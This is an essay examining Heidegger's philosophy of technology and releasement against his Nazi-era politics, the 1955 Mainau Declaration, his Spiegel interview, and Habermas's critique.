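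The speakers in the dialogue anticipate the first of these charges. The scientist says that releasement does not mean "weakly allowing things to slide and drift along", and the scholar suspects that it conceals a higher kind of acting than any found in human schemes. The teacher adds that this higher acting "is yet no activity". Davis concludes in *Will and Gelassenheit* that Heidegger was looking for something that is neither wilful activity nor will-less passivity. *Gelassenheit, the Middle Voice, and the Unity of Heidegger's Thought* relates the word to the middle voice, a Greek verb form that often describes actions that also affect the doer, such as washing oneself. *Letting things Be for themselves* (2018) reads *lassen*, "to let", as enabling, and contrasts it with the imposing kind of thought that belongs to technology.

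Ordinary experience supports Davis. A good listener works hard but doesn't produce what she hears, so it makes little sense to ask whether she is active or passive. Löwith's charge therefore fails as a description of the attitude. But a political critic may be asking what happens in the village. If the villagers listen to their river while a company builds the dam, the farmers lose their land, whether or not listening counts as passive.

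One exchange in the dialogue bears on the charge of submission. The three speakers cannot settle who introduced the word "releasement", and the teacher says that where they now are, everything is in the best order only if it has been "no one's doing". The scientist calls this a mysterious region, "where there is nothing for which to be answerable". They are only discussing a word, but Heidegger wrote these lines in the winter of 1944–45, when Germans had a great deal to answer for, and Habermas built his theory on the idea that speakers must answer for what they say.

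Blok thinks that the critics miss Heidegger's attempt to question the whole contrast, but he also doubts that the will deserves such a complete rejection. He asks whether anyone can criticise the will fruitfully without striving for something, and he looks for a kind of willing that does not force everything into the same mould. Parents, for example, can strongly want a child to find her own way without wanting to control her. Similarly, people campaign, draft and vote to get a law that protects a river in order to let the river be. If Heidegger's followers allowed willing of this kind, releasement could support a demand. But Heidegger excludes it in the dialogue itself, where the teacher says that every will "wants to actualize".

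### The Nobel laureates on Mainau

To show how little scientists reflect, Heidegger told his Messkirch audience that eighteen Nobel Prize winners had issued a proclamation that July calling science "a road to a happier human life". He asked whether they had ever pondered the meaning of the atomic age, and answered "No!"

The statement Heidegger quotes is from the Mainau Declaration of 15 July 1955. The English translation of the speech mentions only Lake Constance, but the German text in Heidegger's *Kleine Schriften* (2022) names the island of Mainau, and the month and number of signatories also fit. In the German text, Heidegger says that the laureates declared this *wörtlich*, word for word. In the extracts printed in the Max Planck Society's *Science's appeal against war*, the sentence reads, "It is, we believe, a path to a happier life for people." Heidegger left out "we believe" and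 what comes next, where the signatories say that they see "with horror" that this same science is giving mankind the means to destroy itself.

The rest of the declaration is about war. The signatories warn that radioactivity could wipe out whole peoples, including neutral ones. They grant that fear of the weapons may be keeping the peace for now, but call it a delusion to rely on this for long. They also doubt that small wars would stay small, since a nation in extreme danger will use any weapon it has. They conclude that all nations must decide to renounce force as a last resort, and that those not prepared to do so "will cease to exist".

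Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission with Fritz Strassmann in 1938, initiated the declaration. He was a prisoner in Britain when he heard about Hiroshima, and according to the Max Planck Society the news dismayed him deeply. In February 1955 he had called on the radio for international control of nuclear weapons. Max Born also signed, as did Werner Heisenberg, whom Heidegger had cited with approval in Munich. The signatories addressed their appeal to political decision-makers in East and West, as Google Arts & Culture notes, and their number eventually rose to fifty-two.

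Heidegger therefore gave his audience a false impression of the appeal by presenting it as part of a public celebration of atomic happiness, alongside the industrial companies that hoped to profit from reactors. We cannot tell from the speech whether he did so on purpose.

A defender could say that Heidegger's point survives. The signatories did not ask what had made it possible for people to see nature as a store of energy, and they never doubted that science was good in itself. Heidegger also knew about the danger of war, but he claimed that a far greater danger would remain once it was gone, because people might come to accept calculation as the only way of thinking. At the same Nobel meeting, the American chemist Stanley had predicted that chemists would soon take living matter apart and change it at will. Heidegger saw this as an attack on human nature and said that the hydrogen bomb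 "means little" in comparison. He saw early how much would depend on the power to alter living things, and his audience was right to find this unsettling.

But Heidegger had defined meditative thinking as asking about the meaning of what we do, and had said that anyone can begin with what is closest. For Hahn, who had discovered fission, that was his own life's work. He and his colleagues asked what it meant and were horrified by what they found. If this doesn't count as meditative thinking because it ended in a demand to governments, then meditative thinking is by definition unable to lead to politics. If it does count, Heidegger's own example refutes him by showing that meditative thinking can lead to a political demand.

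### Whether anyone can brake the atomic age

The passage that most clearly supports the charge of submission comes shortly after the remark about Stanley. Heidegger says that no individual, group, commission of statesmen and scientists, or conference of business leaders can "brake or direct the progress of history" in this age, and that no merely human organization can control it. He had just said that technical progress can never be stopped, because its forces have outgrown the human will.

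Governments have since tested part of this claim. In July 2026 three laureates renewed the Mainau appeal. In the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), the physicist David Gross said that arms-control treaties had cut the number of nuclear weapons by a factor of seven, from about 70,000 at the end of the Cold War. That reduction was a brake by any ordinary standard, and people at conferences achieved it.

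Gross's account of what followed is much bleaker. Almost all the major agreements of the past fifty years have ended or lapsed, and treaties no longer limit the Russian and American arsenals. He puts the risk of nuclear war at about two per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for 34 years is roughly one half (0.98³⁴). The lapses show that political control is fragile, which is a reason to work harder at it. They don't show that the brake never really worked, as someone who agrees with Heidegger might say, because governments let the treaties go and other governments could have kept them.

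Heidegger could also reply that he did not mean the number of warheads. If "the progress of history" means the spread of Gestell, a treaty could abolish every warhead without affecting that spread. On this reading, evidence about warheads does not refute the sentence, but the sentence also gives nobody a reason to stay away from a disarmament conference. A shopkeeper in the audience could hardly have been expected to understand it that way. He heard Heidegger say that commissions and conferences are powerless, three months after eighteen scientists had begged governments to act.

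### The three questions put to both

Heidegger asks each of his listeners to think persistently and to use devices without depending on them inwardly, so the speech does not urge inaction. His request gives some guidance to the doctor with the scheduling program but hardly any to the minister. The laureates ask every state to renounce force, which gives anyone a standard for judging a government. But they are not much more practical than Heidegger, since they don't say which state should disarm first or how the others could check. Their successors in 2026 were more specific. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings report that they called for a replacement for the expired New START treaty between Russia and the United States, and for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, so that an AI system could never make it alone.

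The laureates' position is fairly easy to argue against. A general can object that deterrence has kept the peace, and the laureates already concede in their declaration that he may be right. Heidegger was more open to objections in Messkirch than in Munich, since he raised two himself. A historian can also dispute what he says about rootedness. But nobody could show that waiting without an object had failed, and if he meant only a way of seeing, a successful treaty would not count against what he says about the age.

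Neither text gives ordinary citizens much of a say. The Mainau signatories spoke as Nobel laureates and addressed governments, so citizens appear in the declaration mainly as possible victims. Heidegger invited everyone in the hall to think, and in that respect he was more democratic. But he also told them that no human organization could direct the course of the age, which left them no say in it. A citizen of Messkirch could have practised releasement and supported the Mainau appeal. Saying yes and no to devices was compatible with supporting the appeal, and only Heidegger's claim about commissions and conferences suggested that doing so would be useless.

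## Heidegger's own politics, from the rectorate to the Spiegel interview

When Heidegger told the people of Messkirch that no human organization could direct the course of the age, he contradicted what he had believed in 1933. Back then he expected the Nazi movement to bring about a spiritual rebirth of the West, starting with the universities, and for a year, as rector, he was able to work for it.

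### The rectorate

The professors of Freiburg elected Heidegger rector on 21 April 1933, a few weeks after the government had begun to remove Jews from the civil service. He joined the Nazi Party on 1 May. In his inaugural address he welcomed the end of academic freedom and spoke of the strengths of a people "rooted in soil and blood". In August he introduced the Führer principle at Freiburg, so the minister of education would appoint the rector, who could impose his own deans. In his diary, his deputy, Joseph Sauer, blamed "that idiot Heidegger" for getting the university into this mess.

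Thomas Sheehan, drawing largely on research by the historian Hugo Ott, describes in The New York Review of Books how Heidegger used his position as rector. In November 1933 Heidegger ordered that members of the SA and SS receive financial aid and that Jewish and Marxist students be denied it. He told the ministry that the chemist Hermann Staudinger, who later won a Nobel Prize, had been a pacifist in the First World War, and he recommended dismissing him without a pension. He then proposed a milder punishment, but only because he feared the reaction abroad. He also warned a Nazi official in Göttingen that his own former friend Eduard Baumgarten was no National Socialist and had associated with "the Jew Fränkel". Five months earlier he had asked the ministry to keep Fränkel, a classicist, in his post. In that case too he cited Germany's reputation abroad, and he assured the ministry that he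 accepted the law against Jewish officials.

In 1938, long after leaving the rectorate, Heidegger told the university that his former student Max Müller was "unfavorably disposed" towards the regime, and Müller lost his chance of a lectureship. When Müller asked him to remove the sentence, Heidegger replied that a Catholic must know that everyone has to tell the truth.

Hannah Arendt, another former student, later compared Heidegger to Thales, the Greek philosopher who fell into a well while studying the heavens. The comparison is a poor fit because Heidegger wrote to the ministry about a colleague's pacifism, which went beyond misjudging a political movement from a distance.

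### The appeal of November 1933

On 12 November 1933 Hitler asked the Germans to approve his withdrawal from the League of Nations, and Heidegger campaigned for a Yes. *The Heidegger Controversy* (Wolin 1993) prints an appeal of 10 November in which Heidegger wrote that Hitler was asking nothing from the people, but was giving them "the highest free decision of all", about whether they wanted their own existence. Heidegger added that nobody could vote Yes on foreign policy without also voting for Hitler and his movement.

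In his appeal, Heidegger told every German what to do and on what day, and at a rally in Leipzig he repeated that no one could stay away from the polls. But he allowed no reasons for voting the other way. On his account, a merchant who thought Germany would do better inside the League was voting for Germany not to exist. Heidegger also wrote that the choice was the strongest evidence of the new German reality "independent of the outcome", which left the voters little say. Such an appeal is public and prescribes action, but it falls short of normative politics because it is closed to objections.

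Heidegger gave one reason that could have served as a standard. He said Germany was leaving the League because each people must take responsibility for itself, and that a true community of nations required all peoples to follow this rule. The French could have held Germany to it in 1940. But when German troops entered Paris that June, Heidegger treated the conquest as an event in French philosophy, telling his students that a people can reach a point where it "no longer measures up to the metaphysics that has sprung from its own history".

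A week before the appeal, Heidegger had told students not to let "propositions and 'ideas'" rule their lives, because the Führer alone was German reality and its law. According to Sheehan, the Heidegger scholar Otto Pöggeler takes these "ideas" to be the party programme and its theories of race. If Pöggeler is right, Heidegger was trying to place Hitler above the Nazi Party's own doctrine, and was also taking away the last text students could have appealed to against Hitler.

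### The sentence of 1935

Heidegger resigned as rector in April 1934. He later said he resigned in protest, but Ott's research suggests that he had made too many enemies by forcing deans on departments that did not want them. He still supported National Socialism. Karl Löwith, who met him in Rome in 1936, saw a swastika pin on his jacket and heard him say that it was still the right path for Germany.

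In a lecture course in the summer of 1935, Heidegger said that Russia and America were metaphysically the same, "the same dreary technological frenzy", and that Germany lay between them as if in a pair of pincers. He also said that the books that then passed for the philosophy of National Socialism had nothing to do with its "inner truth and greatness". The text of the course he published in 1953 included a parenthesis explaining this greatness as "the encounter between global technology and modern man".

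If Heidegger wrote the parenthesis in 1935, he already understood Nazism mainly as an episode in the history of technology, which would make the praise stranger but less crude. If he added it in 1953, he was passing off a post-war view as something he had written under Hitler. In September 1953 he told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he could easily have dropped the sentence but had kept it because it belonged historically to the lectures. In 1966 he said that the parenthesis had been in his manuscript all along, and that he had not read it aloud because he was sure his listeners understood him.

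Hartmut Buchner, who helped Heidegger correct the proofs, remembered it differently. He had seen the words "National Socialism" with no explanation after them, and he advised Heidegger to change the sentence. Heidegger refused, saying the change would falsify history. A few weeks later, without telling Buchner, he changed "National Socialism" to "this movement" and added the parenthesis. Walter Bröcker, who had attended the course, recalled another wording, "the movement", which was the Nazis' name for themselves. The manuscript page that could settle the question is missing from the archive in Marbach.

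Buchner's recollection is detailed and hard to explain as a slip of memory, so Heidegger probably did add the parenthesis in 1953. Even if he didn't, his own account is damaging, because it implies that the students of 1935 heard the praise without the explanation.

Habermas knew nothing of the proofs when he protested in July 1953. He worked from the printed text and asked what Heidegger was calling on his audience to do. In the part of his review on this question, which Wolin reprints, he finds a call to heroism. Heidegger set the strong few against the many, and praised a courage that does not shrink from violence and a creative man who can say yes even to his own destruction.

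Habermas also noticed that what Heidegger called for kept changing, while the underlying summons to authenticity and away from decline stayed the same. In 1927 Heidegger praised the decision to lead an isolated private life, in 1935 he praised the violent deed, and after the war he spoke of protection, guardianship and love. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that releasement corrected Heidegger's politics, because a summons that fits both violence and guardianship gives no reason to prefer guardianship.

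Habermas ended the review by asking whether the history of Being could make the planned murder of millions understandable as a fateful error, or whether it was the crime of the accountable people who committed it. Yet he did not want to discard Heidegger's philosophy. He thought that Heidegger had unintentionally encouraged irrationalism, and that it was time to "think with Heidegger against Heidegger".

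### Marcuse's letters

Herbert Marcuse, a former student who later became a leading theorist of the New Left, had already asked Heidegger privately to account for himself. Marcuse had worked with him from 1928 to 1932 and left Germany just before Hitler took power. After visiting Heidegger at his hut in the Black Forest, Marcuse wrote to him on 28 August 1947 that Heidegger had never publicly retracted his speeches of 1933. Marcuse argued that a philosopher can be wrong about politics and will then openly admit it, but cannot be mistaken about a government that had murdered millions of people "merely because they were Jews".

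Heidegger answered Marcuse the following January. He wrote that he had expected from National Socialism "a spiritual renewal of life in its entirety" and a rescue from communism. He said he had recognized his error in 1934, but that speaking out then would have been the end of him and his family. He said he could not make a declaration after 1945 either, because he found the way Nazi supporters were announcing their change of heart loathsome. On the murder of the Jews, he replied that the same held for one of the Allies if Marcuse wrote "East Germans" instead of "Jews". The one difference he mentioned was that the Nazis had kept their terror secret from the German people.

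Heidegger had been blunter in an April 1946 letter to his brother Fritz, quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books. He wrote that the expulsion of Germans from the east exceeded "all organized criminal atrocities" before it.

Marcuse replied in May 1948, asking whether Heidegger had not put himself outside the dimension in which people can still talk to one another. He argued that the Allies had moved people by force, whereas the Nazis had tortured and annihilated them, and that Heidegger ignored this difference when he substituted one word for another. The correspondence ended there, and Marcuse later told Olafson that he and Heidegger had had no contact since.

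Marcuse wanted Heidegger to say in public that he had changed his mind, not to offer a political programme. Nothing in the history of Being prevented him from saying so. Heidegger objected to being associated with others who had made such statements, but that was a reason to write a better one than theirs, and he had nearly thirty years to do so.

### What the Black Notebooks added

Scholars knew a good deal about Heidegger's politics before the first of his Black Notebooks appeared in 2014. He began these thirty-four notebooks of private reflections in 1931 and kept them up for about forty years. According to Quillette's *Heidegger's Downfall* (2023), they fill volumes 94 to 102 of his collected works, and the last of these volumes came out in 2022.

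Heidegger became disenchanted with the Nazis after 1934, as the historian Peter Gordon explains in The New York Review of Books. This was because he thought the movement had betrayed its promise and succumbed to technology like everything else, not because of what the Nazis were doing to their victims.

The notebooks also contain antisemitic passages in the vocabulary of his philosophy. In the late 1930s he used "machination" for the technological force he saw dominating the modern world. He counted the Jews among its symptoms, writing of their "tenacious aptitude for calculating" and their lack of a world. In 1941 he wrote that the role of world Jewry was "not a racial but a metaphysical question". Peter Trawny, who edited the notebooks, regards this as a special kind of antisemitism that belongs to the history of Being.

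In Messkirch in 1955, Heidegger warned against this same calculation, but as the habit of an entire age. His contrast between calculation and meditative thinking does not depend on any opinion about Jews, so the discovery does not undermine it. The discovery does more damage to his history of Being, which allowed him to treat an old prejudice as an insight into the age. He then no longer needed to check the prejudice against actual Jews, although Marcuse and Arendt had attended his seminars.

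### What Heidegger told Der Spiegel

On 23 September 1966 Heidegger gave an interview to Rudolf Augstein and Georg Wolff of the news magazine Der Spiegel, which agreed not to print it until after his death. It appeared in 1976. Sola (2025) points out in *Martin Heidegger e il suo celebre Spiegel-Gespräch* that Heidegger himself brought up 1933 straight away. He said that he had never been involved in politics before the rectorate, and that he had forbidden a book burning and refused to remove books by Jewish authors. Sheehan advises checking all of Heidegger's post-war accounts against other evidence, and dates his support for the Nazis to the spring of 1932 at the latest. Sola finds it scarcely believable that in 1966 neither Heidegger nor the interviewers mentioned the Holocaust.

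In the Spiegel interview, Heidegger said that a decisive question for him was which political system could suit the technological age. He had no answer, and he was not convinced that it was democracy. The interviewers reminded him that he had called democratic and constitutional aspirations "halves". Heidegger asked where he had said this, but he accepted the word. He explained that such efforts do not really confront technology, because people who make them still assume that human beings have technology under control.

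It is reasonable to doubt whether democracy can cope with technology. For example, parliaments that face an election every four years may be bad at dealing with nuclear waste, and one could test this by comparing countries. Heidegger instead faulted constitutional government for its belief in human control. Dictators believe in it at least as firmly, so his complaint gives no reason to prefer either system. He then made matters worse by crediting National Socialism, but not the constitutional state, with moving towards an adequate relationship with technology, although he said the Nazi leaders were too poor at thinking to achieve one.

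Pöggeler read the Spiegel interview as Heidegger's renunciation of all hope in democracy. He also recalled Heidegger saying in the early 1950s that the Second World War had decided nothing about the essence of humanity. Wolin replies that if any war was decisive in this respect, it was this one, which ended fascism as a serious political option in Europe.

The interviewers asked whether philosophy could still influence events, perhaps by guiding individuals. Heidegger answered that neither philosophy nor any other human effort could immediately change the state of the world, and that "only a god can still save us." He said people cannot make this god appear by thinking, but they can prepare, through thinking and poetry, for the god to appear or to stay away. He called this preparation "the first help". Sola reads the line about the god as an admission that philosophy has failed, not as a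 hope for divine intervention.

Augstein and Wolff were not satisfied. They said that politicians, citizens and journalists have to decide here and now, and expect some help from a philosopher, even if it is only indirect. Heidegger answered that he could not help them. He said the questions were so difficult that preaching in public and handing out moral grades would go against the task of thinking.

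When the Spiegel interviewers asked whether a thinker may tell people to wait because something will occur to us in the next three hundred years, Heidegger said that he did not mean this. He wanted to think ahead into the coming time, starting from features of the present that hardly anyone had thought through. He said that such thinking is itself action, in dialogue with the destiny of the world, and he rejected the usual division between theory and practice. He also allowed that a different kind of thinking might have indirect effects, though it would not directly cause a new state of the world.

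These replies describe well how some books have influenced people. A novelist who portrays a slave as a woman with thoughts of her own isn't drafting a law, but some of her readers may later vote for one, and she can't predict how many or when. If Heidegger hoped for this kind of influence, three hundred years is not an absurd time to wait for it, and asking him for a policy misses the point. After his public support for Nazism in 1933, he also had more reason than most to avoid preaching. But the novelist's readers can tell their neighbours what changed their minds, and the neighbours can disagree. Heidegger allows that his thinking may have an effect, but he offers little that a reader could pass on and defend.

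He also restricts who can take part in this thinking. He told Der Spiegel that any reversal of the technological world must start where that world began, so it needs the European tradition and cannot come from adopting Zen Buddhism. He gave the Germans a special task because of their language's kinship with Greek, and reported that when the French begin to think, "they speak German". He added that one can no more translate thinking than poetry. The interviewers objected that people who stopped believing thoughts can be translated would risk provincialism. People outside Europe who are harmed by technology, such as an Indian villager whose valley is about to be flooded for a reservoir, might object more strongly.

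The interview does not support the charge that Heidegger urges inaction. He asks people to think, which he regards as work, and never advises a minister to put off a decision. He says himself that he gives no practical guidance. He also offers very few standards for judging politics. A political system could be judged by whether it confronts technology, but that test does not distinguish a court of law from a secret police.

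It is harder to judge whether Heidegger encourages submission. He means it as a reproach when he calls a technological state the most "submissive and blind" bailiff of technology, and he does not ask people to obey any government. He also says that the world cannot be what it is without human beings. But he tells citizens that they cannot master the power that shapes their lives, and that the institutions they might use to control some of it are only half-measures. A reader who believed him would have little reason to defend a parliament, though no particular reason to obey a dictator either.

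### Agamben's rereading

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben returned to Heidegger's line about the god in *Only a god can save us now*, from March 2025. He calls Heidegger's diagnosis "even more irrefutable and true" today, because art, poetry and philosophy survive mostly in museums and cultural institutions, as distractions from boredom. But he gives a different answer, arguing that the West has lost only a god with a name and that the divine remains. He holds that "the adjective is more important than the noun," and that people who can perceive the divine in a flower, a face or a blade of grass can do without a god they can name.

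This removes the need to wait, because the face and the grass are already here. It also gives the minister slightly more guidance, since she will hesitate to treat a river or a farmer as stock if she sees something divine in them. Agamben does not draw this conclusion, and it would not help her much, because the patients in a hospital that needs electricity have faces too. His word "irrefutable" is weaker praise than he intends. Someone could dispute what he says about museums by pointing to the songs that crowds sing at protests. If no such example could count against the diagnosis, then nobody can check it.

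### The man and the philosophy

Heidegger supported the Nazis willingly, informed on colleagues, and never publicly apologized. In *Work and Weltanschauung*, Habermas (1990) says that Heidegger's behaviour after 1945 provokes moral judgment even more than his engagement under the Nazis does, but warns that this judgment must not distort our view of his philosophy.

Heidegger's Nazism does not by itself show that his philosophy of technology is wrong. Gordon points out that Aristotle defended slavery, and Sheehan that the logician Gottlob Frege was an antisemite, which does not make his logic any worse. Even if Habermas is right that Heidegger's later philosophy grew out of his Nazi episode, this would explain why Heidegger came to believe in Gestell without showing that he was mistaken.

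But Heidegger's philosophy, unlike Frege's logic, concerns how a people should meet its destiny. According to Löwith, Heidegger agreed "without reservations" when they spoke in Rome that his support for Nazism came from his philosophy. He said the basis for that support was his concept of historicity, roughly the idea that people exist by taking over possibilities from a shared past. Laruelle (2022), in *From Heidegger to Dugin and Back*, treats the Black Notebooks as the latest evidence that Heidegger's philosophy and political engagement are closely linked.

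If Heidegger's philosophy led to Nazism by its own logic, its best students should have become Nazis too, but Marcuse, who had studied it as closely as almost anyone, became a Marxist. In an interview that Wolin quotes, Marcuse said he had never heard a hint of Nazi sympathies in Heidegger's teaching. He did find in *Being and Time* a joyless picture of life that suited an authoritarian society, but only in hindsight.

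The biography does show that Heidegger's philosophy was no obstacle to his support for Nazism. He knew it better than anyone, yet he used its language of existence and resolve to campaign for Hitler and never identified anything in it that he had violated by doing so. This supports the charge that the philosophy supplies no standards but does not prove it, because a later reader might find a standard that Heidegger overlooked.

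## Habermas's objection and the replies to it

Habermas argued in 1985, mostly from Heidegger's texts, that the later philosophy contains no such standard. The sixth of the twelve lectures in his *Philosophical Discourse of Modernity*, which appeared in English in 1987, is about Heidegger. Habermas was answering French philosophers such as Jacques Derrida and Michel Foucault, who had learned from Nietzsche and Heidegger to distrust modern reason as a means of domination.

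Like Heidegger, Habermas thought that philosophers since Descartes had pictured reason too narrowly, as something a solitary subject uses to try to control a world of objects. But he argued that people also use reason when they try to settle something by talking, and then they need each other's agreement, which nobody can simply force.

For Habermas, an engineer who tells villagers, "You have to leave by Friday," makes three validity claims that she undertakes to defend: that the water will rise, that she has the right to give the order, and that she means what she says. A villager can ask to see the survey, ask who authorised her, or ask whether the company just wants the land early. If enough of her answers are unsatisfactory, the villagers may start to doubt things they had taken for granted, such as the belief that engineers know best. Habermas thinks societies learn in this way, and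 he looks in Heidegger's later philosophy for any point at which someone could ask such a question.

### The argument in seven steps

Habermas does not number his steps, but they run as follows, with the pages of the English edition:

1. Heidegger reads all modern norms, humanist and racist alike, as claims to power by a subject that wants to master everything (pages 133–134).
2. He holds that argument cannot reach what matters most, and claims a special access to truth for his own thinking (page 136).
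3. This "essential thinking" gives up every empirical or normative question that people could treat by argument (pages 139–140).
4. His talk of Being states nothing that anyone could affirm or deny, yet it demands "resignation to fate" (page 140).
5. The empty resolve of *Being and Time* turns into an equally empty readiness to submit (page 141).
6. Heidegger puts world-disclosure, the opening of a horizon of meaning within which particular statements and actions make sense, beyond the test of truth (page 154).
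7. He arrived at this implausible position because of his involvement with National Socialism (pages 155–160).

Habermas hardly discusses technology in his objection, which draws on Heidegger's Nietzsche lectures of the 1930s and early 1940s and on the "Letter on Humanism". He mentions Gestell only in passing (p. 159), when explaining how Heidegger came to see fascism as another symptom of technology, alongside Americanism and communism. He does not discuss the Munich lecture or the Messkirch speech, so a defender of Heidegger could say that the objection concerns different works.

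Most of Habermas's objection still applies to Heidegger's philosophy of technology. Gestell is a way in which things show up before anyone says anything about them, which makes it a case of world-disclosure. In "The Turning" Heidegger put the question of how to think before the question of what to do, and he never got to the second. He said that people who affirm technology and people who deny it are equally chained to it, which puts two opposed political positions on the same level, much as the Nietzsche lectures do with humanism and racism. Habermas's claim about resignation applies less easily, because Heidegger explicitly denies fatalism in the technology lectures, in passages Habermas does not consider.

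### Humanism and racism

In the Nietzsche lectures, Heidegger defines the modern period as the one in which man becomes "the center and measure of all beings". A declaration of human rights and a programme of racial breeding both fit that definition, so Habermas concludes that Heidegger can no longer tell them apart.

This inference is too quick, because two things can share an assumption without being equally bad, as a nurse and a poisoner may rely on the same pharmacology. The *Letter on "Humanism"* also contains the beginnings of a distinction between humanism and racism. Heidegger says there that he opposes humanism because it "does not set the humanitas of the human being high enough". Racists set most human beings much lower than humanists do, so racism is worse by this measure. Heidegger at least meant to keep the idea that human beings have an essential worth, though, as Wearing points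 out, one might worry that anyone who rejects humanism must also reject that idea.

Heidegger did very little with the idea of human dignity. The higher dignity he describes is that of the "shepherd of Being", who keeps watch over how things come to light, and he never says what one person may not do to another because of it. A prisoner can appeal to his rights against a guard who beats him, but it is hard to see what he could appeal to in the "Letter". When Heidegger compared political systems for *Der Spiegel* twenty years later, he did not mention human dignity and asked only which of them confronted technology.

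Habermas notices that Heidegger's criticism of modernity needs some standard. He finds one in the idea that Western metaphysics is reaching its completion and that the present must decide whether another beginning will follow (p. 134). One could use such a standard to rank whole ages, but not to rank two constitutions of the same decade.

### Whether argument is a kind of control

Heidegger had a low opinion of argument because he thought that philosophers who argue keep treating whatever they discuss as an object to be secured, and so stay inside the attitude they want to question. If he was right, Habermas begs the question by demanding reasons for and against, as Heidegger's defenders complain.

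Habermas finds a good answer in Heidegger's own Nietzsche lectures of 1939. In a chapter headed "Mutual Understanding and Calculation", Heidegger says that people can deal with one another by calculating, as factors they can count on, but that they do not come to understand each other this way. To reach an understanding is to think the same about a matter or, where opinions differ, to establish in what respects people agree and disagree. Habermas's own view is much the same. He finds it odd that Heidegger thought only his own critique of metaphysics could produce this insight, since the American pragmatists Peirce and Mead, as well as Wittgenstein and Gadamer, had started from something similar. If arguing can be a way of understanding another person, it is not always a form of control, and Heidegger loses his general reason for distrusting it.

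Heidegger did not pursue the thought because he had long had a low opinion of ordinary conversation. In *Being and Time* he described everyday life with other people as a "dictatorship of the others", in which everyone says what one says and nobody in particular answers for it. Committee meetings can be like this, but people also interrupt them to say that the figures are wrong.

The remaining reply is Heidegger's protest against Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason. He quoted Angelus Silesius against it, who wrote that the rose is without why and blooms because it blooms. This is true of roses and of much that people love, and a man who asks his wife to justify her affection has misunderstood it. But Habermas asks for much less than Leibniz did. He wants reasons from people who claim something from others, as a minister does when he floods a valley. The example of the rose doesn't count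 against this demand, because a rose claims nothing from anyone.

Any proof that people ought to argue is itself an argument, so someone who prefers to recite Silesius's poetry commits no fallacy. But reciting poetry doesn't entitle him to expect the villagers to move out of their houses.

### The questions Heidegger gave up

Since the end of the eighteenth century, philosophers have complained that modern life loosens the ties between people. Habermas takes this complaint seriously and thinks we can investigate what causes the loosening. He says on page 139 that Heidegger turned these tangible troubles into an intangible destining of Being that only philosophers administer. Suppose that patients in a hospital feel they are treated as stock. Someone who looks for causes will ask about budgets and doctors' hours, and who decided on them. Someone who blames Gestell could ask the same questions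 without contradicting Heidegger, but Heidegger gives them no reason to think the answers matter.

Habermas also argues that a thinker who stops checking what he says about society still has opinions about it. In his view, Heidegger's judgments on mass civilisation, publicity and technocracy were the stock opinions of a certain generation of German professors, and Heidegger's philosophy only made them sound deeper. Habermas wrote this almost thirty years before the antisemitic passages in the Black Notebooks came out, and his criticism came close to predicting them.

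### Why Heidegger wrote no ethics

Heidegger knew that readers wanted an ethics from him. In the "Letter on Humanism" he recalls that a young friend asked him, soon after *Being and Time* appeared, when he would write one. He grants that the ethical bond needs "the greatest care" at a time when technological man is at the mercy of mass society. But he had reasons for declining to supply rules or values.

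His argument against values is the better of the two. To call something a value, he argues, is to make it an object of human estimation, so even a believer who declares God the highest value degrades God. An agency that credits a river with a "recreational value" of so many euros per visitor similarly measures the river in the same terms as the electricity. Villagers who object to this are not being sentimental. But a norm need not be a value in this sense. A villager can appeal to the rule against drowning people without estimating anyone's worth.

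Heidegger's other reason is that only an assignment from Being can truly bind people. He makes this claim in the text in *Pathmarks*, where he connects the Greek word for law, *nomos*, with a verb that means "to assign". He has a point, because people feel little obligation to follow rules that make no sense within their way of life, as colonial administrators often discovered. But Heidegger, who had called the Führer Germany's law in 1933, gives no way to tell an assignment from Being from an order that somebody has made up. With the laws he dismisses as fabrications of human reason, people at least know where to take their complaints.

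O'Brien argues, against many readers, that Heidegger did not give up on ethics altogether. O'Brien stresses that the dangers of the technological age lead Heidegger, in the "Letter", to call for an "originary ethics" that would start again from what a human being is. This clears Heidegger of indifference. But an account of what human beings are still has to say something about what they owe each other, and in the "Letter" Heidegger treats rules about this as secondary. He calls thinking a deed that surpasses all practice, but he also describes its accomplishment as "inconsequential", so he is open about its limited use to someone in government.

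### From resolve to submission

Habermas states the charge of submission in the terms of speech-act theory, which separates what speakers do in saying something from the effects they have by saying it. A man who shouts "Fire!" warns people, and he may also cause a panic. According to Habermas, Heidegger demands resignation when he talks of Being, and the effect is to make readers ready to obey an authority he never identifies. Habermas points to the language of the "Letter", in which Being calls, and human beings belong to it and heed it.

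Habermas offers no evidence for his claim about Heidegger's effect on readers, and he even mentions that some of them had drawn anarchist conclusions. He is also wrong that Heidegger's later writings have no content that one could dispute. Historians can dispute, for example, Heidegger's claim that the physicists' way of seeing nature came before the machines.

But Heidegger does not say what could bring about a different understanding of Being or how anyone would notice it coming, which is what a citizen would need to know. In Messkirch he added that no commission or conference can direct the course of the age. This discourages political action but does not demand obedience, because it leaves people free to look for another way to act or to give up.

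Habermas traces this emptiness to *Being and Time*, where Heidegger praised resolve without saying what to resolve upon. He softens this charge of decisionism a little on page 155, allowing that the early ideal of an authentic life still served as some check. After the war, he says, even that was gone, and the same formula could accommodate blind submission or subversive refusal, depending on the mood of the time. Such opposing readings do little by themselves to prove that a philosophy is empty. Hegel had both conservative and revolutionary followers, as Habermas recounts in the same book, and few people would call Hegel's philosophy of the state empty. Whether a philosophy is empty depends on whether one camp can show from the text that the other is wrong. In Heidegger's case, a reader can rule out the conquest of nature, but not much else.

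### Aristotle and the thrown stone

The most important step in Habermas's objection is a claim about truth. He grants that a language determines what its speakers can say, so that when its rules change, the conditions under which their sentences are true also change. But he denies that the language determines whether those conditions are met. A physician who thinks in terms of the four humours sees an excess of blood where a modern doctor sees an infection, and his vocabulary gives him symptoms to look for and remedies to try. The patients he bleeds still get weaker, and if enough physicians notice this, they may give up the vocabulary itself. Habermas objects that Heidegger leaves out this process, in which experience can change the language through which people understand the world.

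Kolb (1991), in *Heidegger and Habermas on Criticism and Totality*, found an example that supports Habermas. Heidegger said in a lecture course that Newton's law of inertia would have made no sense in the fifteen hundred years before it, because people experienced nature differently. Aristotle, for instance, thought a stone naturally moves down. But Kolb points out that the Greek atomists believed atoms go on moving or resting until something hits them. Aristotle argued against them, which he couldn't have done if he had found their view senseless.

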